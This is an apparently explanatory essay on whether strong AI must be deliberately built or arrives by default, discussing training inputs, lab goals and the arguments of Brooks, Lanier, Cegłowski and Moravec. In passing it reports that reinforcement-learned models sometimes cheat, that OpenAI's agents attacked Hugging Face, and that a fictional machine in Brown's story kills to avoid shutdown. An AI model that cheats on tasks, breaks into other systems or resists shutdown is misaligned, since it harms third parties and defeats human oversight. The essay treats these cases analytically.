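# Whether strong AI must be built on purpose: data, effort and the idea that it arrives by default

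## What "by default" and "deliberate" mean, and what goes into building a strong AI system

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People who expect it disagree about how it will arise. Some think it takes deliberate engineering and very large amounts of data and computing power. Others think it will arrive by default, because cheaper hardware, commercial incentives and competition between developers will produce it whatever any single developer wants. A third view, which fits neither side neatly, is that developers work hard to make models bigger and the abilities then appear without anyone designing them.

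If strong AI needs a huge deliberate effort, it seems natural to conclude that the world would see it coming and could stop it, along with the far stronger systems that might follow. If it arrives by default, that reassurance seems to disappear. Both conclusions depend on what "deliberate" and "by default" mean, and people use each term to mean several different things.

### Strong AI and superintelligence

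Older writing contrasts strong AI with weak or narrow AI, meaning software that does one kind of human task. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gave software that matches faces to passports as a case of the narrow kind. For the strong kind he pointed to the ordinary person, who can drive a car, talk about pretty much any topic, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. His standard is breadth; no genius is required. (Some philosophers also use "strong AI" for a machine that is conscious. The dispute about how strong AI arrives concerns only what a system can do.)

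Developers now mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they differ slightly on how capable a system must be to qualify. Google (2025) defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition of strong AI above. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as what goes far beyond that.

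Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called it an "ultraintelligent machine". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. This argument still drives much of the worry about superintelligence. A more recent term, "powerful AI", is closer to superintelligence than to strong AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses it for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such a model.

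### The four inputs

When people now talk about approaching strong AI, they mostly mean large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand, and training requires compute, data, algorithms and engineering work.

Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations, and buy it as specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them.

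The model learns from data, chiefly text, which developers measure in tokens (a token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word). Most of the model's content comes from this data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) calls language models "knowledge-in" systems because their structure comes from a complex environment that already contained facts and rules, whereas a crystal's structure comes from simple parts interacting in simple ways.

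Compute and data are tied together. A common approximation for the first stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and doubling the text doubles the bill.

Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, adjusting its parameters and mixing the data. Better methods reach the same performance with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and it means that a compute requirement that looks enormous one year may look smaller a few years later.

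Engineering work is everything people and, increasingly, machines do to make the other three work together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an unusually concrete account of it. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge the model, build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and then add the ideas that worked to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Compute also limits the loop, and OpenAI expects that limit to matter more as others ease. Coding agents now do some of this work. By mid-August 2026, the company counted 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. An agent-workday measures running time and is a poor guide to value, and people at the company still set the research priorities.

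### The two training stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts each parameter slightly, so that "Paris" would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The procedure includes no explicit instruction in grammar, geography or programming, but a model that has picked up some of each can predict text more easily. Krakauer and colleagues note that many people were surprised that this training led to syntax, working code, factual recall and writing in any style.

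Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Google DeepMind describes a simple early example, in which its DQN program learned to play 49 Atari video games from the raw pixels on the screen, with no instruction except to maximise the score. For a language model, the equivalent of the game is a training environment, a purpose-built set of tasks with automatic scoring. One task might be to fix a piece of faulty software, with tests that pass only once the fault is gone.

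Developers usually fit other steps around these two, such as training on examples of well-followed instructions, and they call everything after pretraining "post-training".

The two stages differ in how much of the result developers intend. In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the tasks and the scoring, so if a model gets better at repairing software after practising software repairs, the developer intended that improvement. The developer does not choose the model's method, which sometimes turns out to be cheating. In pretraining, the target is so general that nobody specifically aimed for most of the abilities the model gains. Amodei says that training is closer to "growing" something than to "building" it, which is a fair description, though the growing takes a lot of work.

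### What "deliberate" covers

"Deliberate" combines intention and effort, but either can occur without the other. A company that spends billions on placing advertisements makes a great effort without intending to build strong AI. A person who copies the finished parameters of someone else's model in order to run it acts intentionally but with little effort. Arguments about prevention rely mostly on effort, because an outsider could notice or withhold the large inputs involved.

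Whether strong AI is built deliberately also depends on whose decision we consider. A laboratory can decide carefully to build it even if the society around it has made no decision about it.

### What "by default" covers

Saying that strong AI will arrive by default generally means that it will come about unless someone acts to stop it, but people who say this can have three different situations in mind.

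Strong AI arrives by accident if it comes about without anyone intending to build it. Someone might think, for example, that payment networks, logistics software and advertising auctions, each built for its own job, will one day be so large and interconnected that they amount to a general intelligence. She believes strong AI will arrive by accident, but she can reject every other sense of "by default", because no developer in her story is trying to improve AI or wants strong AI.

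An ability arrives as a by-product if developers intend to build better AI but do not intend that ability. For example, a researcher might train a model to predict text and find that it can reason by analogy, though he never trained it to. He accepts that abilities arrive as by-products, but he may still reject the other two senses of "by default". He may think that nobody will stumble into strong AI without a long programme aimed at it, and that such a programme will go ahead only if governments choose to back it.

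Strong AI arrives by incentive if developers fully intend to build it and ordinary incentives, such as profit and the fear of a rival, are enough to produce it without any collective decision. An investor could believe that developers must deliberately build every useful ability separately, with purpose-made data and tasks, and still be sure that somebody will fund the work.

Arrival by incentive is the most confusing sense of "by default" because it is compatible with an enormous amount of deliberate work. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document about how it wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's development of a potentially dangerous technology as a "calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. "Regardless" has to mean regardless of what Anthropic does, since other developers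 would still have to build the AI. Strong AI can therefore be both deliberate and "by default" in this sense, and evidence that it takes great effort does not refute a person who thinks it arrives by incentive.

Fiction about accidental AI is often about unwanted by-products of deliberate work. Koch's review in Scientific American opens with Fredric Brown's 1954 story "Answer", in which engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets, ask the resulting machine whether there is a God, and learn that now there is one. When one of them reaches for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The engineers worked to build a better machine, but they did not want it to be able (or inclined) to protect itself.

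"By default" is also a weaker claim than "inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that emerging technologies tend to develop towards profit, but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses are profitable. Someone with that view can accept that incentives would produce strong AI under present rules and still think that different rules would change the outcome.

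### Unintended and unforeseen abilities

The by-product sense needs one more distinction. An unintended capability is an ability that the developers did not aim the training at. An unforeseen capability is one whose appearance nobody predicted, whether or not anybody was aiming at it. Writers on AI use the word "emergent" for both. Krakauer and colleagues found it applied to sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow, which is a claim about prediction, and also to abilities that models were not explicitly trained to have, which is a claim about aims. (They would prefer to reserve the word for something stricter, a new and simpler internal organisation that goes along with the ability, and they point out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent at all, because such systems arise by design.)

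A capability can be intended or unintended, and foreseen or unforeseen, and all four combinations occur. Better next-token prediction from a larger model is both intended and foreseen. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a Go world champion, was intended, but Google DeepMind says observers considered the achievement a decade ahead of its time, so at least its timing was unforeseen. A capability can also be foreseen without being intended. For example, a company that trains a model to write better software can expect it to get better at finding security holes, whether or not the company wants that.

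Arithmetic is the usual example of an ability that was arguably both unintended and unforeseen. On a test of three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Later work showed that some jumps like this become smooth improvements under a more gradual measure of success. If that is true here, the ability was perhaps foreseeable, but that would not make it intended, because how researchers score a test has no bearing on what the developers were aiming at. Much of the argument about emergence wrongly uses evidence on one of these questions to settle the other.

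### What the leading laboratories say they are building

Whether anyone intends to build strong AI is no longer hard to find out. The leading American laboratories say so on their own websites.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, lists three main goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In September 2026 OpenAI repeated its target date of March 2028 for the automated researcher, but admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to systems that fully improve themselves. Altman (2025) had earlier called creating AGI "our brick in the path of human progress".

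Meta's stated goal is more ambitious. *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 note signed by Mark Zuckerberg, describes superintelligence as "now in sight" and the company's vision as bringing personal superintelligence to everyone. Zuckerberg adds that Meta has the resources to build the "massive infrastructure required", so he evidently expects it to be expensive.

At Google, the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than the current boom. Demis Hassabis told Fortune that he and his colleagues, who started DeepMind in 2010, wanted it to be the first company to build AGI. When he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, he wrote to staff that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and felt it was close. Pichai and Hassabis present his new job as a chance to shape what AGI becomes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

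Microsoft is a partial exception. Suleyman leads its MAI Superintelligence Team, but he wants it to build "humanist superintelligence", systems that tend to stay within one domain, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. He rejects talk of a race to AGI. A system that beats every doctor at diagnosis but does nothing else would not count as strong AI under the definition above, let alone superintelligence.

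Statements like these deserve some skepticism, because they also help attract investors and staff, the companies mean different things by the same words, and announcing a goal is no evidence of being able to reach it. But they are good evidence of intention, particularly alongside the spending. The leading developers are therefore not well described as heading towards strong AI by accident, though an accidental arrival remains conceivable elsewhere. This doesn't rule out the other two senses of "by default". A company that wants strong AI may not want, or know about, every ability its models pick up on the way, and several companies wanting it at once is what we would expect if incentives were driving its arrival.

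### From effort to prevention

Even if strong AI takes great deliberate effort to build, it doesn't necessarily follow that people can see it coming and stop it. The effort might go unnoticed, even if people could stop it once they saw it, or they might see it and still be unable to stop it.

Large AI projects tend to leave traces, such as data centres, chip orders and announcements on company websites. But if important abilities arrive as by-products, an observer could know the size of every training run and still be wrong about what the resulting models can do. A better algorithm is also easier to hide than a data centre, because it may fit in a short document.

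Even when people must work hard and visibly to build something, others may be unable to stop them. A tower block takes years of effort in full public view, but a neighbour who objects can do very little, while a planning authority can halt it with a letter because it has the power to refuse permission. AI developers themselves describe that kind of power as mostly missing in their field. Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that would make coordinated slowing possible. Suleyman sees a collective action problem, in which less safe versions of superintelligence may develop faster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry must slow down, but also that declining to build may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026)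 describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, each of whom would have to be stopped separately or by agreement.

These are interested parties, since a company has an obvious reason to say it cannot stop alone. Builders can stop themselves for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI made that decision itself, so the pause is weak evidence about whether anyone outside the company could have imposed one.

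## The view that strong AI has to be willed and worked for

Between 2014 and 2016, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had caused public alarm, several technologists made versions of the argument that strong AI was still centuries of hard work away, so nobody yet needed to settle who could stop it. Rodney Brooks said that intelligence needs new understanding as well as faster computers. Jaron Lanier said that what we call AI is mostly the hidden work of other people. Maciej Cegłowski said that AI improves when developers give it large amounts of data, so a program left alone with its own code wouldn't improve much. People tend to group these arguments together as "AI is harder than you think", but they reach different conclusions, and some have held up better than others.

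### Brooks and the aircraft on the branch

Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to direct MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he told people worried about malevolent AI to relax. He granted that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made real progress, and that a machine could now tell whether a picture showed a cat. But the machine didn't know that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander, couldn't explain how it knew what it knew, and didn't want anything. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in existence, but it can't tell a person from any other obstacle. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles until the noise stops, without knowing that people have anything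 to do with the dirt.

He then compared AI with flight. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only very recently got one to land on a branch, which birds do all the time. Faster computers helped a little, because they run the mathematical software, but the advance came from working out the equations for a stalling wing.

His argument runs roughly like this:

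1. To threaten people on purpose, an AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of humans, and hands or other tools that could outdo theirs.
2. Deep learning provides at most a small part of this.
3. More computation doesn't fill the gaps. Somebody has to understand the problem first, as with the branch.
4. Each missing ability is much harder than landing on a branch.
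5. So a dangerous AI is probably centuries away, and thousands of researchers will have to work hard on it first.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, whose main support is one well-chosen analogy. Step 5 also includes a length of time that doesn't follow from the other steps. If those steps were all true, we would know only that the work is hard, not how quickly thousands of well-paid people would get through it.

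In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks estimated that human-level AI would need at least a hundred years of "concerted effort", and probably hundreds, because some things just take a long time. One of his examples was the detection of gravitational waves. Einstein predicted them in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful method of detection in 1967, and nobody detected one until 2015. Another was controlled nuclear fusion, which people have been predicting is forty years away for more than sixty years. Both are good examples of slow science, but he picked them because they were slow, and a list of problems solved sooner than expected would suggest the opposite.

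### What Cyc showed

Brooks also used an example from within AI: Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand, as millions of carefully written logical sentences about the world and how its concepts connect. Brooks said the project had lasted twenty years, though Lenat began it in 1984, so thirty would be closer. A program can reason from such sentences. For example, given that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, it concludes that Fluffy is a mammal.

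Brooks explained that any program in this style of AI would run just as well if someone replaced "cat" with "g0537" and "mammal" with "g0083". The person reading the output supplies the meaning. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, and adding more sentences to the list does not solve it.

Brooks called Cyc a heroic effort that had not led to an AI with even a simple understanding of the world. He told a similar story about Open Mind Common Sense, a website where Pushpinder Singh of MIT let ordinary people type in everyday facts. Singh's software extracted millions of relationships from their contributions. Other researchers found both collections useful, but nobody had done anything game-changing with them.

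Brooks has a stake in this history, since he spent much of his career promoting a rival approach, in which robots react to the world directly and store no description of it. But his verdict on Cyc is hard to dispute, and he took it as a sign of how deep the problem goes. Cyc is less helpful to his argument in another way, because Lenat had plenty of intention and effort but lacked a method that needed less labour per fact as it grew. If a person has to write each fact, ten times as much knowledge takes roughly ten times as much labour, and much of common sense consists of things nobody would think to write down as facts. In pretraining, by contrast, a developer pays for the compute to process text that other people have written for their own reasons, and nobody decides which facts the model should pick up.

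Cyc is evidence that hard work isn't enough. But it seems to give little support to the idea that the right method must come from a better understanding of the mind, because the method that succeeded involved less explicit understanding than Cyc did.

### The replies to Brooks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply fully concedes that the knowledge needed to design a general AI may lag far behind the computing power needed to run one, but denies that Bostrom's worry depended on thinking otherwise. It was the futurist Ray Kurzweil who expected human-level AI to follow smoothly from improving hardware, and he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test around 2029.

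MIRI mainly objected to the first step of Brooks's argument. An AI needs no malice or humanlike will to be dangerous. It only has to plan well, meaning that it finds sequences of actions that score highly by some standard, and model the world accurately enough for the plans to work. MIRI quoted a similar reply to Brooks from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, whose concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extremes, because its objective doesn't penalise extreme values. A scheduling program designed only to shorten delivery times may leave drivers no time to sleep. MIRI cited a small real case, the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software made millions of automatic trades in 45 minutes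 in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million.

This reply removes some of Brooks's requirements, but not all of them. Planning in the open world takes a lot of knowledge about the world, and Brooks could say that this was always the hard part.

Brooks and MIRI disagreed about how much demand there would be for the work. Brooks had written that nobody was really trying to connect broad knowledge to robots, since the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. MIRI thought computer scientists would probably develop planning and scientific reasoning anyway, because these abilities are so useful, and that there are economic incentives to make them more powerful and more general. In the terms used earlier, this is arrival by incentive. If MIRI is right, the need for "thousands of scientists and engineers" is not much of an obstacle, because employers will have reason to hire them.

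People who replied to Brooks also noticed that he clearly contradicted himself. He had cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts did no better than anyone else, and the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions, whenever they were made. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but then said it would take centuries. Sotala pointed out that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be confident in either direction.

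MIRI made the same point with Brooks's own subject. A well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would build a heavier-than-air flying machine within 60 years, but no good reason to be confident that it was centuries off. MIRI added that we might be in the position of someone in 1750, and that Bostrom himself thought the experts of the day put too little probability on late dates. In a 2013 survey, the median answers from leading researchers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Brooks could have answered that we know something about timing when a problem visibly needs several unsolved pieces. That would have justified "probably not soon", but not a forecast as late as the year 2500.

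### Lanier's translators

Lanier (2014), a computer scientist best known for his early work on virtual reality, started from machine translation in *The Myth Of AI*. For three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could take two dictionaries and translate between the languages. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that they could instead match a new document, phrase by phrase, against a huge collection of existing human translations. The results weren't artful, but they were usable.

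The collection also goes stale because news, references and slang change every day, so companies have to keep gathering new examples from millions of translators, most of whom don't know about it. Lanier concluded that the translation service is not a freestanding machine, and that calling it an artificial intelligence hides the people whose work it depends on and makes it easier not to pay them. He contrasted translators with the makers of buggy whips, whom the car made unnecessary, because the service still needs translators' work even as it takes away their income.

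He saw a similar dependence in recommendation engines. If most users have been choosing from an engine's suggestions, their choices mainly measure how well the suggestions worked, and the engine learns little about what people would have liked without it. It needs some data on behaviour it hasn't influenced.

The translators' example is a good argument that AI takes a great deal of human work, but a poor one that anybody has to will it. The translators did an enormous amount of work, but they did it for their clients. Hardly any of them meant to build a translation machine, and many would have objected if asked.

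Lanier's one comment on timing was that people who see progress accelerating often conclude that the goal must be near, which he called absurd when nobody knows how far away the goal is. He also rejected the "historical determinism" of those who think smarter-than-human machines are inevitable. But unlike Brooks, he didn't quantify his ignorance, so Sotala's objection doesn't apply to him.

Lanier's view of the danger is more open to objection. He imagined cheap drones built to assassinate people and asked whether it matters if teenagers or a program direct them. He thought the drone was the problem in both cases, and that worrying about the program distracts from controlling the device. That argument works for drones but less well for an AI agent that breaks into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in 2026, because there the dangerous device is an ordinary network connection.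 Russell's point applies in both cases, since a device does more harm when whoever or whatever directs it makes better decisions. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI complained that some participants in the discussion around Lanier's piece had misunderstood the standard case and probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom.

Lanier still holds his main view. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports an interview in which he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a large language model is better understood as something like Wikipedia, a vast document made by many people. The difference, he said, is that the model's contributors are less visible and took part far less voluntarily. He said the black box contains only people, in the form of their data and their work. He wants an economy that pays them, an idea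 he calls data dignity, and was somewhat amused that chatbots now write fluent defences of it.

He says this way of looking at a model changes nothing technical, so better models can't refute it. Even a system that outperformed every human scientist would still have learned from human writing. For the same reason, we can't use this view to judge whether such a system is near. But his 2014 claim that the supply of human work has to continue could turn out to be false, depending on how developers now produce their data.

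### Cegłowski and the robot comedian

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk in which Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself to godlike ability almost overnight. He gave a fair account of six premises behind the idea: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many kinds of mind are possible, including some far smarter than ours; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself.

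He then made fun of the result with a story about a team that builds a robot to tell jokes. The robot gradually becomes good enough to help redesign itself. After the researchers go home on Friday, it spends the weekend improving the part of itself that makes improvements. On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing.

His most relevant reply, which he called the argument from actual AI, was that the successes of the time came from putting huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks, much more than from radical advances in algorithms. A trained network is also hard to interpret, so it has no identifiable part that the program could keep adjusting to become smarter. Improving it means retraining it on more data, so a program can't do what the robot comedian did, alone, over a weekend. He added that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, and that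 if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a chip again.

Cegłowski's account describes fairly well how today's language models came about, though he gave it in October 2016, before the method behind them appeared. But he gave reasons to doubt only that a program could improve itself in isolation, and real AI systems operate inside companies that have data centres, engineers and money. OpenAI's coding agents, for example, help to build better models using the kind of surrounding infrastructure that his islanders lacked. People still set the priorities, so this is some distance from his robot comedian, but AI already plays a part in improving AI.

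The premise about retraining has weakened too, because reinforcement learning can improve a system without people producing more examples, at least where automatic scoring is possible. Cegłowski also noticed that anyone who believes data leads to AI will want to collect as much of it as possible. He found this socially harmful, but it helps his opponents' case because it means that the belief itself motivates the work.

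He and Lanier both compared the fear of superintelligence to a religion. The comparison may help explain why some people hold that fear so fervently, but it is irrelevant to whether superintelligence can be built.

### Brooks's forecasts in 2026

In 2014, Brooks said that if we were "spectacularly lucky" we would have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Strictly speaking, nobody can call that forecast wrong yet, because the 30 years end in 2044 and people still dispute whether any existing system counts as strong AI. But we can already test his reasons for it.

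In November 2014, the month Brooks's essay appeared, Google showed a program that had captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee". Brooks later warned against reading much into this, because a person who could write that caption could also say roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The program had learned to turn coloured pixels into strings of words, and it couldn't answer these questions or even process them.

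He was right about that program. Any leading chatbot now answers such questions easily, and will also explain that cats are closer to dogs than to salamanders. How this happened matters for his argument. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell says that the 2020 edition of his textbook already described all the technology underlying large language models. It covered how to build transformers (the network design these models use) and how to train them on enormous collections of text. The example available then was GPT-2, which wrote grammatical paragraphs that nobody expected to be true. If he were updating the book now, he would first write that the models have grown.

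This weakens step 3 of Brooks's argument. Developers found a general method, applied it at a much larger scale, and got a range of abilities that in 2014 seemed to need separate breakthroughs. Nobody worked out the equations of common sense the way Tedrake's field worked out the equations of stall. However, more computation did not produce these abilities "by itself", since the transformer, published in 2017, was a new idea, and developers have added a lot of further training since.

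In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. In January 2018 he had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He was right about the date and the papers. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, so this was a good forecast of how fast research ideas spread, with very little in it about what machines would be able to do.

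He remains unimpressed by much of what language models do. In his view they have learned which word is likely to come next and know no facts, so they produce things that sound like answers. When he first used ChatGPT, for help with some low-level Apple programming, it recommended functions that didn't exist. He accepts that coding assistants have made real progress since then, though in what he calls a narrow field, and expects the important work of the next decade to go into mechanisms that constrain models. Unreliability is a real limit, but in 2014 his complaint was that the relevant science had hardly started.

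His record on robots is much better. These are some of his 2018 forecasts, with the state of each as he describes it in the January scorecard and in Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*:

| Ability | Earliest date he gave | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that gets around almost any US home | 2026 (laboratory demonstration) | No demonstration that copes with clutter and even a single step |
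| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 (demonstration), 2028 (in use) | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
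| Robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | "Not at all there" |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks scores his own forecasts, and a forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" some year counts as correct if it never happens. He also excludes demonstrations he regards as theatre, such as humanoid robots dancing on hard floors. Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) repeats his scores approvingly without testing them. Still, many people thought his dates were gloomy in 2018, and by his account they were, if anything, too optimistic. He argues that machine learning won't give robots the sense of touch and control of force needed to care for a frail person, and that these require new materials, design and engineering. In robotics, the view that strong AI has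 to be willed and worked for seems to be holding up.

It doesn't support the forecast about strong AI, though, because strong AI as defined here concerns intellectual work. A system could match people at nearly all intellectual work and still be unable to help someone out of a bath. Some dangerous actions also don't require hands. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had none, and it mattered little to the company whether they had intentions in Brooks's sense.

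So "centuries" was never justified as a confident forecast, and it looks much worse now than it did when Sotala objected to it. More moderate scepticism survives. According to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, whose caution Brooks had praised in 2014, told Libération in October 2026 that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, gives a rule of thumb that it takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to get from a new research idea to a really solid laboratory demonstration. If strong AI still needs one or two ideas that nobody has had, that rule suggests it will take decades rather than centuries.

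The claim that strong AI takes a lot of work has held up far better than the claim about how long the work would last. In his January scorecard, Brooks traces today's networks from a 1943 model of the neuron, through Frank Rosenblatt's work in the late 1950s and the training methods of the 1970s and 1980s, to the deep networks of around 2012. Researchers largely abandoned the approach several times during that period. Training a new language model now costs billions of dollars and requires new power generation and data centres full of expensive chips.

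But Brooks also concludes that those costs create an "incredible financial incentive" to replace today's artificial neurons, network designs and learning methods with something cheaper. He expects many researchers to try, with no clear winner by 2036. He may be right about the date. His view of the incentive has moved close to what MIRI told him in 2015, because the expense of the work gives somebody a reason to pay for a way around it.

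## The view that strong AI arrives whatever anyone chooses

If the expense of AI gives somebody a reason to pay for a cheaper method, any one developer's decision may not matter much. Technological determinists hold a similar view of technology in general, that it follows a course which human choices can delay but not change. People who apply this view to strong AI cite the falling price of computers, the evolution of the human brain, the laws of physics and the history of invention. Most of these arguments show at best that strong AI is possible, or that it isn't absurdly difficult. Only the argument from the history of invention is a serious case that nobody could hold it back.

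### Matching the brain's speed

In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, but the machine was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec decided that the field lacked computing power, and over the following decades he tried to work out how much human-level AI would need.

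Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Moravec started with the retina, whose job people understand fairly well. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer that matches the retina must carry out

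$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion, for the whole brain. The argument is then:

1. The brain does the equivalent of about $10^{14}$ operations per second.
2. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a $1,000 machine will reach that speed by about 2030.
3. AI improves roughly as fast as the computers that AI researchers can use.
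4. So machines will match human intelligence at about that time.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his own forecasts had changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $10^{12}$ | A million linked microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | No new estimate | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
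| Mid-1980s | $10^{13}$ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

The last tenfold increase in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power came from a single change of method, scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The early forecasts also assumed a huge deliberate project, and Moravec turned to ordinary declines in computer prices only after he stopped expecting anyone to fund one.

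Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029. Davis (2021) reports in *Whose Singularity?* that Kurzweil also predicted that engineers would reverse-engineer the entire brain by the 2020s or 2030s, and that by 2040 machine intelligence would be at least a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence combined. Davis adds that people have been predicting human-level computers since the 1940s and have set a later date whenever a predicted one passed.

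Moravec had some evidence for step 3. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* describes a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990, when AI programs ran on machines that executed about a million instructions per second, which he estimated was roughly the power of an insect's brain. Once researchers' machines reached a hundred times that speed in the 1990s, computers began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

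But the stall counts against the view that hardware brings AI by default, because cheap hardware helped AI only when somebody chose to spend money on it. Computing became much cheaper throughout those thirty years, yet individual AI programs gained almost nothing from it, because research budgets shrank and the field bought cheaper machines. Chess programs were an exception because computer companies spent money on them for the prestige of winning.

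Speed alone is also not enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) noted in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the Japanese K computer could already do $10^{16}$ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain, yet nobody had used it to produce strong AI. Moravec could reply that a supercomputer is little use to AI researchers who can't get time on it, which is why he based the date of his forecast on cheap machines.

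A more serious problem is that he estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and today's developers also have to train one. The example model described earlier needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations of training, which would take a machine that does $10^{14}$ per second about 1,900 years. So even if a home computer matches the brain on schedule, nobody will be able to train a leading model on it, and it certainly won't become intelligent without training.

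### What evolution managed without trying

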